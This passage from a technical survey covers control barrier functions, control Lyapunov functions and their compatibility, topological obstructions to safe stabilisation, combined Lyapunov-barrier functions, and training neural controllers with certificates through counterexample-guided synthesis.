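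Dropping the slack would not help, because the program would then have no solution at (3, 0) and would require extreme inputs nearby. Let θ be the angle around the edge of the obstacle, measured from (3, 0). For k = 1 and γ(r) = r, the smallest input that satisfies both inequalities is a sideways velocity of V/(2 sin θ). Its magnitude is 225 at both θ = 0.01 and θ = -0.01, but the directions are opposite.

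The safety filter stops at the same place. Suppose the proposed input is -∇V = (-x1, -kx2), which follows the steepest descent of V. At (3, 0) the filter adds (3, 0) to the proposal (-3, 0), so the point comes to rest. Along the edge of the obstacle, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the disc and leaves the part along the edge, which gives

θ' = sin θ (2 + (1 - k) cos θ).

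For small θ this is approximately (3 - k)θ, so 3 - k is the eigenvalue of the motion along the obstacle's boundary. In the direction across the boundary, h' = -α(h) brings the point back to it. If k is less than 3, a small deviation from (3, 0) grows and the point slides around the obstacle. If k is greater than 3, the deviation shrinks and (3, 0) attracts nearby trajectories.

For k = 1, θ' = 2 sin θ. A point on the edge slides around to θ = 120°, where the line to the target no longer passes through the disc, and continues to the origin. Only starting points on the half-line x1 ≥ 3, x2 = 0 end at (3, 0). For k = 5, the eigenvalue is -2, and (3, 0) attracts every starting point on the edge with θ between -60° and 60°. It also attracts an open region behind the obstacle, because V is steeper in the x2 direction and the controller steers towards the x1 axis first.

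The values of V along the edge explain the difference. Near (3, 0),

V ≈ ½(9 + (k - 3)θ²),

so for k = 5 the point (3, 0) is a local minimum of V along the edge. V is 4.5 there and 5 at θ = ±60°, and a controller that only ever descends cannot climb out. For k = 1, (3, 0) is a local maximum along the edge.

### Which undesired equilibria attract

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that the quadratic program can create undesired stable equilibria. For x' = u and a convex V, an undesired equilibrium can occur only on the boundary of the safe set, where ∇V = c∇h for some c ≥ 0. They prove that it is asymptotically stable if the matrix H_V - cH_h is positive definite, where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives. Geometrically, this condition means that the level set of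 V curves more sharply than the obstacle.

This condition is stricter than necessary. For the disc with k = 5, the matrix has entries -2 across the edge and 2 along it, so it isn't positive definite, yet (3, 0) is stable. Only the entry along the edge matters, because the active CBF inequality already controls the motion across it. The same happens in the paper's simulations, which use V = 3x1² + 0.5x2² and an obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). At the top of the obstacle, the entries are 3 along the edge and -2 across it, but trajectories still converge to that point, including one that starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle.

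Reis and colleagues propose rotating V while the system runs. They replace V(x) with V(Qx), where Q is a rotation that the program can change through an extra input. A second barrier function keeps ∇V and ∇h from becoming parallel near the obstacle. In their simulations, the undesired equilibrium disappears and the trajectories reach the origin, both for x' = u and for two systems with drift. The theorem requires a V that isn't rotationally symmetric, a convex h and an input matrix g of full rank. Tan and Dimarogonas note that the paper assumes without proof that the enlarged program has a solution.

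Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, accept undesired equilibria as long as they do not attract. They call a CLF compatible with a set of CBFs if the quadratic program creates no stable equilibrium other than the minimum of V. This differs from requiring that a common input exist. In the disc example with k = 1, V and h conflict at (3, 0), but V is compatible in their sense because (3, 0) is unstable.

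They linearise the closed loop at each boundary equilibrium to test whether that equilibrium is unstable. The test applies to general control-affine systems with several obstacles, provided the unsafe sets don't overlap. When V fails the test, their controller gradually reshapes V towards a compatible function. For the disc, that would mean lowering k from 5 to below 3. The method for finding the new shape is limited to quadratic V and h, and to systems that are either linear or driftless with a full-rank input matrix. Reis and Aguiar also mention an alternative that perturbs the constraints of a safety filter to break a deadlock, but warn that it can push the system out of the safe set if the deadlock is on the boundary.

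### Why a bounded obstacle always leaves an exception

No choice of V can make trajectories converge from every starting point in the disc example. Mestres and Cortés, building on an argument by Braun and Kellett, show that if the unsafe region has a bounded component, no locally Lipschitz controller can both keep the safe set invariant and stabilise the target from every point in that set. A strictly compatible pair would yield such a controller, so no such pair exists.

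In the plane, this is because a closed loop around the obstacle can't move off it without crossing it. Suppose every point on the loop follows its trajectory. With a locally Lipschitz controller, neighbouring points stay close over any finite time, so the loop may stretch and bend but doesn't break. If every point converged to the target, the entire loop would lie in a small ball around the target after some finite time and would no longer surround the obstacle, so some trajectory must have crossed the obstacle. In three dimensions, the same argument works with a closed surface instead of a loop.

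The wall in the cart example causes no such problem, because the region beyond it is unbounded and nothing can encircle it. The problem does arise for a vehicle that moves in the plane and has to avoid a pillar. The unsafe region is technically unbounded here too, because the state includes velocity and every velocity at the pillar's position is unsafe. But a loop of resting positions around the pillar still cannot be shrunk to a point without crossing the unsafe region, so the argument applies.

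Rotating V does not avoid the obstruction. If every run begins with the same rotation and the combined system is locally Lipschitz, the positions still depend continuously on the starting point, so the loop argument still applies. The method of Reis and colleagues must therefore fail from some starting points, even if it removes every equilibrium on the boundary. For example, the program might have no solution there, or the controller might jump.

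One way around the obstruction is to accept a small exceptional set of starting points. For k = 1, this set is a half-line with zero area, and any sideways disturbance moves the point off it. Starting points near the half-line do converge, but can do so slowly. On the edge of the obstacle, a point that starts 0.001 radians from (3, 0) takes about 4.1 time units to reach 120°, and each tenfold reduction in the initial angle adds 1.15 time units.

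Another remedy is to certify fewer starting states. With k = 1 and unlimited inputs, V and h conflict only at states on the half-line behind the obstacle. The part of the safe set within 2.9 of the target contains none of these states. The obstacle cuts a notch into the edge of this region, so no loop within the region goes around the obstacle.

A discontinuous controller can also cover the half-line, for instance by passing the obstacle on one side when x2 ≥ 0 and on the other when x2 < 0. The loop then breaks at the half-line, so the argument no longer applies. But if measurement errors keep changing the apparent sign of x2, the controller may keep reversing and never get past the obstacle. Hybrid controllers avoid this by storing the chosen side in memory and changing it only when the state is well past the dividing line.

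### Conflicts without an obstacle to go round

Even if the unsafe region has no bounded component, a system that one controller can keep safe and another can stabilise may have no controller that does both. Mestres and Cortés give the example

x1' = -x1u, x2' = -x2u,

in which the input moves the state only along the straight line through the origin. With u = 0 the state never moves, so every set is safe. With u = 1 the system converges to the origin from everywhere. The safe set is closed and bounded, contains the origin, and near the point (0, 5) looks like a disc of radius 1 centred at (-1, 5).

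The x2 axis touches this disc at (0, 5). A safe controller must have u ≤ 0 on the boundary just below that point, where moving towards the origin would take the state out of the safe set, and u ≥ 0 just above it, where moving away from the origin would do so. A continuous safe controller must therefore output zero at (0, 5), so a system that starts there never reaches the origin.

If a single locally Lipschitz controller is both safe and stabilising, a compatible pair of certificates exists for any closed and bounded safe set with ∇h nonzero on its boundary. Their converse theorems give V and a suitable α for h, and the controller satisfies both inequalities at every state.

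Mestres and Cortés also state a theorem that a strictly compatible pair exists for a closed and bounded safe set if one controller makes h' > 0 on the whole boundary and another stabilises the target from a region containing the set. As stated, the theorem contradicts their own obstruction. Suppose a circular fence of radius 10 around the origin encloses the disc obstacle, and x' = u. The controller u = ∇h meets the first condition and u = -x meets the second, but the loop argument still rules out a strictly compatible pair. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption that at least excludes unsafe regions with a bounded component.

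### Searching for a compatible pair

Researchers use sum-of-squares programs to find compatible pairs for polynomial systems. *SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2023) encodes the two conditions this way. Several methods search for V, h and a polynomial or rational controller that satisfies both inequalities. In *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions* (2024), Dai, Jiang and colleagues point out that such a search misses a compatible pair when every controller that satisfies both inequalities has some other form, and they give a test that does not involve a controller.

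It relies on Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear inequalities. At a fixed state, the CLF inequality, the CBF inequality and any limits on the input are all linear in u. They have no common solution exactly when some nonnegative weights combine them into the contradiction 0 ≤ -1. At (3, 0) in the disc example, with γ(r) = r, the inequalities are

3u1 ≤ -4.5 and -2u1 ≤ 0.

Multiplying the first by 2/9 and the second by 1/3 and adding them gives 0 ≤ -1, which proves the conflict.

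V and h are therefore compatible on the region where h ≥ 0 and V ≤ 1 if no state in it has such weights. Dai and colleagues write each weight as a square to keep it nonnegative, and treat the weights as variables alongside the state. Checking compatibility then means checking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. By the Positivstellensatz, a theorem of algebraic geometry, there is no solution exactly when a certain polynomial identity exists. A sum-of-squares program can search for this identity, but only up to a fixed degree, and Dai and colleagues also use a simplified form of the identity to keep the program small. A successful search proves that V and h are compatible, but they may be compatible even if the search fails.

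They construct a pair by alternating between multipliers and certificates in the usual way, which enlarges the region where the pair is compatible. They tested the method on a small nonlinear system and on a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables. The quadrotor converged to its goal from several starting states without touching the ground. The topological obstruction does not arise here because the ground has no bounded component.

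Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025), in *Safe-by-Design*, do search for a polynomial controller along with the pair. Their system, a satellite with the inertia of the Hubble telescope, has six state variables, torque limits of 1.2 newton metres, and rotation limits of 0.5 degrees per second about one axis and 0.2 about the other two. With a quadratic h and a V of degree four, the computation took just over a minute on a desktop computer.

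They then use the pair without any slack. At each state, their controller minimises

L(x, u) + V'(x, u) subject to h' ≥ -α(h),

where L is a running cost, positive except at the target with zero input. The polynomial controller from the search satisfies the constraint and makes this sum at most zero. The minimum is therefore also at most zero, so V' ≤ -L and V falls everywhere except at the target. If V and h were incompatible, this argument would fail, and Olucak and colleagues note that a slack variable does not resolve incompatibility either.

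In simulated rotations of 75, 90 and 110 degrees, this controller settled fastest of the six they compared. The standard program with slack, using a compatible pair computed in advance, also reached the target but was among the slowest. They caution that the ranking depends on tuning, and the simulations used the same equations as the design.

### Several barrier functions at once

Real systems usually have more than one limit, and barrier functions can conflict with each other as well as with V. Slack in the CLF inequality doesn't resolve conflicts between barrier functions, so the quadratic program may have no solution. Reis and Aguiar note that systems without drift are an exception, because u = 0 satisfies every CBF inequality inside the safe set.

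Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, prove compatibility for a broader class of systems, with m inputs and m outputs, such as positions or angles. Each output must stay between a lower and an upper limit, which gives 2m barrier functions. Differentiating each output until the input u appears gives m coefficient vectors of u, which must be linearly independent. Each pair of limits then confines one linear combination of the inputs to an interval whose width is a positive gain times the distance between the limits. Because the combinations are independent, the controller can keep all of them within their intervals at once.

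Suppose the cart has a second wall at x1 = -1. With both gains equal to 1, the two barrier conditions are

-1 - x1 - 2x2 ≤ u ≤ 1 - x1 - 2x2.

The interval always has width 2, so a valid input exists at every state. The learned controller u = -x1 - x2 lies inside it whenever the speed is at most 1.

The resulting safety filter is locally Lipschitz and has a closed-form solution. Cohen and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated planar quadrotor. The filter contains no CLF inequality, though they analyse how much it degrades tracking of a desired trajectory. The result also assumes unlimited inputs. At position -1 with velocity 2, the cart is still in the invariant set that the two barrier functions define, but it must brake with u ≤ -2. If its motor can only deliver inputs between -1 and 1, no available input satisfies both conditions.

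## One function for both properties, and when it exists

A controller that uses a separate CLF and CBF may reach a state where no input satisfies both inequalities. Designers can avoid this by merging the two functions in advance, as long as some input can always make the merged function decrease. Romdlony and Jayawardhana proposed such a function in *Automatica* in 2016 and called it a control Lyapunov-barrier function (CLBF). Later papers kept the name but changed the definition, because the original conditions cannot hold when the unsafe region is an obstacle that the system must go around.

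### The 2016 conditions

Mestres and Cortés restate the original definition. Let C be the safe set, with the target in its interior. W is a continuously differentiable function on the whole state space. It must be bounded below and proper, which here means that every set W ≤ c is closed and bounded. W is a CLBF if it also meets four conditions:

- W is positive at every unsafe state.
- W is zero or negative at some state.
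- No point is a limit both of safe states with W > 0 and of unsafe states.
- At every safe state other than the target, some input makes W fall.

Sontag's formula, with W in place of V, then gives a controller that makes W fall along every trajectory in the safe set. A trajectory that starts with W ≤ 0 therefore cannot reach an unsafe state, where W is positive. A trajectory that starts at a safe state with W > 0 cannot reach one either, because by the third condition it would first have to pass through states with W ≤ 0, and W cannot rise from there.

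*Construction of Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions from CLF–CBF Pairs* (Wang and Krstić, 2026) describes the 2016 construction as combining a separately designed CLF and CBF. The simplest combination is a weighted sum, W = V + λB + κ, with B = -h, a weight λ > 0 and a constant κ. Any input that lowers V without raising B also lowers W. The third condition is harder to meet because it requires W to be zero everywhere on the boundary of C.

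A small example shows the difficulty. A point moves in the plane with x' = u, its target is the origin, and the safe set is the unit disc centred at (0.5, 0):

h = 1 - (x1 - 0.5)² - x2².

B is zero on the circle, so W = V + κ there. If V = (x1² + x2²)/2, its value on the circle ranges from 0.125 at (-0.5, 0) to 1.125 at (1.5, 0), so no constant κ makes W zero on the whole circle.

### Obstacles and unbounded safe sets

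In a 2020 *Automatica* comment on the 2016 proposal, Braun and Kellett showed that no function meets its conditions if the unsafe set is bounded. The result extends to any unsafe set with a bounded component, because a control Lyapunov-barrier function would yield the kind of controller that the topological obstruction rules out.

For x' = u, some input makes W fall exactly where its gradient is nonzero, so within the safe set W may be level only at the target. If W is the height of a landscape, the obstacle is a hill above height zero, the ground just around it lies below zero, and far away the ground rises without limit. Some path from the hill to the distant high ground has the highest possible lowest point. The ground must be level at that point, since otherwise a small shift of the path would raise it. The point is safe because W is negative there. It is not the target, because the target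 is the lowest point of the landscape and a path through it could go around it on higher ground. W therefore has a second level point in the safe set, where no input makes it fall.

Mestres and Cortés prove that no CLBF in the 2016 sense exists for an unbounded safe set C either, unless C is the whole space. If the unsafe set is bounded, Braun and Kellett's result applies. If the unsafe set is also unbounded, the boundary of C extends to infinity. This is a contradiction, because W is zero on the boundary and the set W ≤ 0 is bounded. The argument needs at least two dimensions. On a line with x' = u and safe set x ≤ 1, the function x² - 1 meets all the conditions. For the cart, the result rules out a CLBF for the invariant set x1 ≤ 1, x1 + x2 ≤ 1, which the high-order barrier function produced, because the set's boundary is unbounded.

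For closed and bounded safe sets, Mestres and Cortés's theorem on the existence of a strictly compatible pair also states that a CLBF exists, but the fenced disc obstacle is a counterexample to both claims. Their proof builds W from -h near the boundary and a scaled, shifted V further in, then smooths the join. Each piece decreases under one of the two controllers that the theorem assumes. At the join, however, the gradient of W is a mixture of the two pieces' gradients, and the assumptions do not guarantee an input that makes W decrease there. The construction works if, wherever the pieces meet, a single input makes V decrease and h increase.

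### A Lyapunov function with the right level set

Quartz and colleagues use a simpler definition. A CLBF for C is a continuously differentiable, positive definite function W on an open set D containing C such that

- at every state of D other than the target, some input makes W fall,
- W ≤ 1 exactly on C, and W = 1 exactly on its boundary.

W is thus a CLF with the boundary of the safe set as one of its level sets. If C is closed and bounded, the usual argument for sublevel sets proves both stability and safety. For the cart and V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2², the function W = V/1.25 is a CLBF for the ellipse V ≤ 1.25.

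The off-centre disc needs a new function. The sublevel sets of V = (x1² + x2²)/2 are discs around the origin, and the largest one inside the safe set has radius 0.5 and covers a quarter of its area. The function 1 - h = (x1 - 0.5)² + x2² has the right level set, but its minimum is at (0.5, 0) instead of the target. To construct a function with both features, let λ(x) be the factor by which the disc must be scaled about the origin for its edge to pass through x. The point x/λ then lies on the original circle, so

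|x|² - x1λ - 0.75λ² = 0, which gives λ = (√(x1² + 3|x|²) - x1)/1.5.

Let W = λ². It equals 1 on the circle, is smaller inside and larger outside, and its level sets are scaled copies of the circle that shrink onto the target. Under u = -x the state moves straight towards the origin and λ shrinks in proportion, so λ' = -λ and

W' = -2λ² = -2W.

W measures how close a state is to both the target and the edge. It is 1/9 at (0.5, 0) and 1/4 at (-0.25, 0), even though the second point is nearer the target.

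Suppose training has produced the controller u1 = -x1 - 3x2, u2 = 3x1 - x2, which spirals into the origin. V falls everywhere except at the origin, since V' = -|x|². But at (0.5, 1), the top of the disc, the controller gives u = (-3.5, 0.5), which moves the point up and out of the safe set. W rises there, so checking W' reveals this fault, which checking V' would miss.

Quartz and colleagues give a one-dimensional version, x' = -x with safe set [-2, 1]. Their method yields W = x² for x ≥ 0 and W = x²/4 for x < 0.

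### From a compatible pair to a single function

Their main theorem concerns a closed and bounded safe set C with the target in its interior. It uses a weaker form of strict compatibility than Mestres and Cortés do. At every state of an open set around C, except the target, some input must make V fall. On the boundary of C, a single input must make V fall and h rise at the same time, but this is not required elsewhere.

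The theorem also requires some regularity near the target. One sufficient assumption is the small control property, which means that small inputs can make V decrease when the state is near the target. The other is that a linear controller stabilises the linearised system and makes the quadratic part of V decrease. Under either assumption, a strictly compatible pair implies that a CLBF exists.

Conversely, W gives the strictly compatible pair V = W and h = 1 - W, because any input that decreases W also decreases V and increases h.

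To build W from a pair, Quartz and colleagues first construct a controller. At each state away from the target, they choose an input that makes V decrease. On the boundary, the chosen input must also make h increase. They then blend these local choices, as Artstein did for a CLF alone. The blend gives no weight on the boundary to inputs chosen for interior or exterior states, so the blended input satisfies both inequalities there. Near the target, the blend changes over to the linear controller or, under the small control property, to a controller from Sontag's formula.

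Under this controller, h rises at every boundary point, so a trajectory can cross the boundary only inwards and only once. Every trajectory that converges to the target from outside C must cross the boundary. A trajectory that starts inside C, at a point x other than the target, crosses the boundary when followed backwards in time. If it didn't, there would be starting states in C from which the system took arbitrarily long to get closer to the target than x. That is impossible, because convergence from a closed and bounded set inside the region of attraction is uniform. Each state x other than the target therefore has a unique crossing time T(x), positive outside C and negative inside. By the implicit function theorem, T is continuously differentiable away from the target, because h changes at a nonzero rate at the crossing.

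The last step rescales a Lyapunov function. By a converse theorem, the closed loop has a smooth Lyapunov function V0 on its region of attraction. Its value may vary along the boundary of C, as V does on the off-centre circle. Let p(x) be the point where the trajectory through x crosses the boundary, and define

W(x) = V0(x)/V0(p(x)).

All states on one trajectory share the same crossing point p(x), so the denominator V0(p(x)) stays constant as the system moves, and W decreases whenever V0 does. W equals 1 on the boundary of C. Inside C, the state has already passed its crossing point, so V0(x) < V0(p(x)) and W < 1. Outside C, the state has not yet reached its crossing point, so W > 1.

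For the off-centre disc, V = |x|²/2 and h are strictly compatible, because under u = -x, h' on the circle is x1 + 1.5, which is at least 1. The trajectory through x crosses the circle at x/λ, at time ln λ. With V0 = V, the formula gives W = |x|²/|x/λ|² = λ², the function found above.

W may fail to be continuously differentiable at the target, where trajectories with very different crossing points come close together. Replacing W with ρ(W) fixes this, where ρ is an increasing function that is flat enough near zero and satisfies ρ(1) = 1. Quartz and colleagues state that this smoothing is unnecessary under the linearisation assumption, but it can be necessary even then. One example is the system x1' = -x1, x2' = -3x2, with the unit disc centred at (0, 0.3) and V0 = |x|². At the point (s, 0), the slope of W in the x2 direction is about -0.63/s, whose magnitude grows without limit as s goes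 to zero. The theorem still holds, because the smoothing step works with or without the linearisation assumption.

### When no single function exists

Therefore, if a closed and bounded safe set has no CLBF, every CLF and CBF for it that meet the regularity assumption must either conflict somewhere on the boundary or be compatible only without a margin, so searching for another such pair cannot solve the problem.

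The cart in the unit disc is such a case. A CLBF would be constant along the circle, so at (1, 0) its gradient would point along the x1 axis. The cart is at rest there and the input changes only the velocity x2, so W' would be zero whatever the input. Therefore no CLBF exists for this disc. Yet the learned controller u = -x1 - x2 keeps the cart inside the disc and brings it to the target. The absence of a CLBF rules out only controllers that do the task robustly, with every boundary state moving strictly inwards. An arbitrarily small push at (1, 0) takes the cart out of the disc, and no input can bring it back immediately.

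### Patching a pair under input limits

The formula with the crossing point requires the trajectories of the closed loop, which are rarely available in closed form. Liu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls*, builds W directly from V and h. Let q = 1 - h, so that the safe set is q ≤ 1. By continuity, strict compatibility on the boundary extends to a band 1 - ε ≤ q ≤ 1 just inside it. Scale V so that V ≤ 1 - ε on the whole safe set, and let b(q) be a smooth function that rises from 0 at the inner edge of the band to 1 at the boundary. Then

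W = (1 - b)V + bq.

W equals V in the interior and q on the boundary. In between, the chain rule gives

W' = (1 - b)V' + (b + (q - V) db/dq) q'.

Neither coefficient is negative, because q ≥ V in the band. Any input that makes both V and q fall therefore makes W fall.

For the off-centre disc, V and q conflict only on the segment between the target and the disc's centre, where q ≤ 0.25, so ε = 0.5 is safe. With V = (2/9)|x|², which is at most 0.5 on the disc, the patch gives a second CLBF for the same safe set.

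The method takes input limits into account. If |u| ≤ ū, the input can lower V at a rate of at most ū|L_g V|, so V can fall exactly where

L_f V < ū|L_g V|.

In the cart's ellipse, an input limit of 0.83 is enough for this to hold at every state other than the target. The learned controller u = -x1 - x2 requires inputs of up to 1.22 there. A motor limited to 1 could not always deliver those inputs, but a different controller could still use that motor to keep the cart in the ellipse and bring it to rest.

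On the boundary, the same bounded input must lower both V and q. Liu uses versions of Farkas' lemma to turn this requirement into formulas with no "there exists an input" in them. dReal, a program that decides whether such formulas can hold over the real numbers up to a chosen tolerance, then checks them. If there are several limits q1, ..., qN, Liu first merges them into

q = (1/τ) ln(e^(τq1) + ... + e^(τqN)).

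This exceeds the largest qi by at most (ln N)/τ, so the certified set lies slightly inside the true one.

Liu tests the method on two systems. The first has two states, x1' = u and x2' = -sin x1 - u, with |u| ≤ 1. Its merged barrier function has a stationary point near (0.13, 0.94), away from the target, so it could not serve as a Lyapunov function by itself. Patching it with a suitably scaled V = x1² + 2x2² fixes this. The second system is a power converter with three states and two inputs, each between -2 and 2. Checking compatibility took 166 seconds for the first system and 75 for the converter, while checking the barrier condition alone took less than a tenth of a second for each. For both systems, Liu reports larger certified regions than those from the sum-of-squares designs of Dai and colleagues. But both systems have few state variables, and the multipliers for the input limits add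 variables to the check.

### Functions that grow without limit at the boundary

Another kind of CLBF goes to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. In 2022 Meng and co-authors proved smooth converse theorems for systems that are both stable and safe. Mestres and Cortés point out that the function in the main theorem is of this kind, so a controller based on it would be undefined at the boundary.

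Wang and Krstić build this behaviour into their definition. Their W is defined only on the interior of C, where it is positive definite, and at every state except the target, some input makes it decrease. W must also be proper on the interior, so every set where W ≤ c is closed, bounded and separated from the boundary. This definition allows unbounded safe sets. It is consistent with the result of Mestres and Cortés, which relies on W being finite and constant along the boundary.

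Wang and Krstić look for W as a function F(V, h) that increases with V and does not increase with h. Writing F_V and F_h for its partial derivatives, the chain rule gives

W' = F_V (V' - κh'), with κ = -F_h/F_V ≥ 0.

F_V is positive, so the sign of W' depends only on κ, the weight on safety relative to stability. Where L_g V = κL_g h, the input has no effect on W, so the drift alone must decrease W, which requires L_f V < κL_f h. Since κ depends only on V and h, the same value must satisfy this condition at all such states with the same V and h.

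A weight of zero always passes this test, but W then ignores the boundary. To make W infinite there, κ must grow fast enough as h goes to zero. Wang and Krstić prove that W cannot be proper if κ has a finite integral up to h = 0 over some range of values of V. Growth like 1/√h is therefore too slow, while growth like 1/h is not ruled out. Once κ is known, F solves the first-order partial differential equation

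F_h + κF_V = 0,

which means that F is constant along the curves dV/dh = κ(V, h) in the plane of V and h. Assigning a value to each curve, in increasing order, gives F.

Their linear example has three states, grows like e^(1.26t) when left alone, and must stay in the half-space x1 + x2 < 1. With V = |x|²/2, h = 1 - x1 - x2 and κ = V/(h(1 + V)), the equation gives

W = Ve^V/h.

If V and h are compatible with α(r) = br and V can be made to decrease fast enough relative to its value, the construction simplifies to V divided by a power of h. For the off-centre disc, V/h is a valid CLBF. But the power cannot be arbitrarily large. V/h^20 has zero gradient at about (0.11, 0) and (0.37, 0), and since x' = u, no input can make it decrease there.

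Wang and Krstić compare two controllers on the nonlinear system x1' = x2³ + u, x2' = u, with safe set |x1| ≤ 1. Both simulations start from (0.9, 1.2) and use a gain of 0.3. The controller based on V = x1²/2 + x2⁴/4 drives the state across x1 = 1. The controller based on W = V - ln h, where h = 1 - x1⁴, keeps the state inside the safe set and steers it to the target. A second nonlinear system gives the same outcome. In both examples, Wang and Krstić prove that W decreases at every state in the interior of the safe set, and the simulations only illustrate this result.

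### Allowing creases

All these functions are differentiable, so none can cover every safe state around a bounded obstacle. Meng and Liu (2026), in *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, drop differentiability and require only that W is continuous. They start from an optimal control problem. Let η(x, u) be a running cost that is zero only at the target with zero input and goes to infinity at the edge of the obstacle. V(x) is the lowest total cost, over all input signals, of travelling from x to the target, and it is infinite if every route fails or hits the obstacle. As in Zubov's method, W = 1 - e^(-V) compresses this to values between 0 and 1. Where W is differentiable, it satisfies

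min over u of [∇W · (f + gu) + (1 - W)η(x, u)] = 0.

W is below 1 exactly at the states from which the system can reach the target safely.

For x' = u and a disc obstacle, a state directly behind the disc has two routes of equal cost, one around each side. V is the lower of the two costs, so it has a crease along the half-line behind the obstacle. Meng and Liu replace the gradient with proximal subgradients, the slopes of downward-curving parabolas that touch the graph of W from below. No such parabola exists at this kind of crease, so the decrease condition imposes no constraint there. However, the resulting controller may be discontinuous, and at the crease it must steer around one side or the other.

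The running cost must also grow fast enough near the obstacle. Meng and Liu illustrate this with the system x' = -x + u, the safe set |x| < 1 and the running cost (x² + u²)/√(1 - |x|). With zero input, the total cost from a start near the edge is at most 4/3, because the system quickly leaves the region where the running cost is high. W therefore approaches at most 0.74 at the edge, when it should approach 1. Dividing by 1 - |x| instead makes the total cost go to infinity as the start approaches the edge.

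Meng and Liu note that the formula with the crossing point needs a second equation to determine T, whereas their W solves a single equation. But they neither give an explicit formula for W nor compute it numerically. They also assume that a possibly nonsmooth CLF and CBF are compatible near the boundary. Whether this assumption is necessary remains open.

### One function or two

The four definitions differ mainly in what W does at the edge of the safe set.

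| Definition | Where W is defined | Value at the edge | Smoothness | Unbounded safe sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romdlony and Jayawardhana | Whole state space | 0 | Continuously differentiable | Excluded in two or more dimensions |
| Quartz and colleagues | An open set around C | 1 | Continuously differentiable | Outside the equivalence theorem |
| Wang and Krstić | Interior of C | Infinite | Continuously differentiable | Allowed |
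| Meng and Liu | Whole state space | 1 | Continuous, may have creases | Allowed |

A single function makes the controller simpler. The controller has to satisfy only one inequality at each state, which is always possible if W is valid, and Sontag's formula does this without an optimisation program or slack. Checking a learned controller also only requires checking the sign of W'. For closed and bounded safe sets, the equivalence theorem shows that a single function exists for every task that has a strictly compatible pair.

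Compatible pairs cover more cases than CLBFs. The cart's unit disc has a compatible pair but no CLBF, and Mestres and Cortés note that unbounded safe sets can have compatible pairs even though they have no CLBF in the 2016 sense. A pair is also easier to revise. If an obstacle moves, a CLBF has to be rebuilt, while a pair needs only a new h and another compatibility check.

Neither a single function W nor a separate pair V and h always leaves the controller more freedom. At the point (0.5, 0.6) in the off-centre disc, the input (-1, 0.5) satisfies the conditions on V and h with α(r) = r, but it makes W = λ² rise. The input (1, -0.4) makes W fall, but it violates the condition on V because it makes V rise.

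When the inequalities of a pair conflict, a program with slack relaxes the convergence requirement to keep the system safe. A CLBF doesn't prioritize safety in this way. If a weak motor or a model error prevents W from falling, the proofs of stability and safety both fail, although the system remains safe until W reaches its value at the edge.

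## Training a neural controller and its certificate together

The certificates described so far come from formulas, polynomial searches or a known closed loop. These approaches may all fail for a neural controller, so researchers often represent the certificate as a second neural network and train it. Dawson and colleagues trace the idea of a neural Lyapunov function to 1994. They date one of its first practical uses to 2018, when Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained one for a simulated pendulum with a fixed controller. Later methods train the controller and certificate together, so training can also change the controller wherever the certificate's inequalities fail.

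### From inequalities to a loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a single number computed from a finite set of states, but a certificate has to satisfy several inequalities at infinitely many states. The hinge penalty [z]₊ = max(0, z) turns each inequality into a term in the loss. For a condition c(x) ≤ 0, [c(x)]₊ is zero where the condition holds and equals the size of the violation elsewhere.

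For a Lyapunov function V and a barrier certificate B, a typical loss is

L = λ1 avg [ε|x|² - V]₊ + λ2 avg [V' + ε|x|²]₊

+ λ3 avg₀ [B + δ]₊ + λ4 avgᵤ [δ - B]₊ + λ5 avg [B' + γB]₊.

Here avg is the average over all sampled states, avg₀ over the sampled starting states and avgᵤ over the sampled unsafe states. The first two terms penalise a V that is not positive or does not decrease. The next two push B below zero at the starting states and above zero at the unsafe ones. The last penalises violations of the CBF inequality with α(r) = γr, written for B = -h. The weights λ set the importance of each condition, and the small margins ε and δ make the training conditions slightly stricter than the theorems require.

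The derivatives V' = ∇V · (f + gπ) and B' both depend on the controller π, so if V rises at a sampled state, training can reshape V, change the controller's output, or both. Dawson and colleagues distinguish three settings: engineers can train with the certificate loss alone, combine it with a reinforcement learning reward, or combine it with a penalty for departing from an expert controller that is too slow to run in real time.

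A quadratic program can compute the control input from a CLF or CBF, so neither needs a separate controller network. The loss then penalises the program's slack at each sampled state. Dawson and colleagues trained a CLF for a pendulum this way, using 10,000 states and a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They also trained a CBF on 100,000 states for a satellite that had to stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from another. They weighted errors in separating safe from unsafe states 100 times as heavily as slack.

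### Training on counterexamples

A loss of zero shows only that the sampled states satisfy the conditions. Suppose the cart's controller is fixed at u = -x1 - x2, and training may adjust one weight a in

V = 1.5x1² + ax1x2 + x2².

The rate of change is V' = -ax1² + (1 - a)x1x2 - (2 - a)x2². Suppose the training states are (1, 1), (1, -1) and their mirror images, and a starts at 0. V' is -1 or -3 at these states, so the loss without margins is already zero. But V increases wherever the velocity has the same sign as the position and less than half its magnitude. For example, V' = 0.08 at (0.8, 0.2).

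Most methods therefore search for such states and train on them:

1. Sample some states and train the networks until the loss is zero or nearly so.
2. Search the region for a state that violates one of the conditions.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training states, usually with some of its neighbours, and resume training from the current weights.
4. If the search finds none, stop.

This procedure is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. For the cart, adding the counterexample (0.8, 0.2) introduces the penalty [0.08 - 0.76a]₊, and training raises a to about 0.1053, where the penalty reaches zero.

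If the search in step 2 is exhaustive and finds no violations, every state in the region satisfies the conditions, and the stability and safety theorems apply. If the search only samples states or follows gradients towards larger violations, it can miss some, so finding none doesn't prove that the conditions hold throughout the region.

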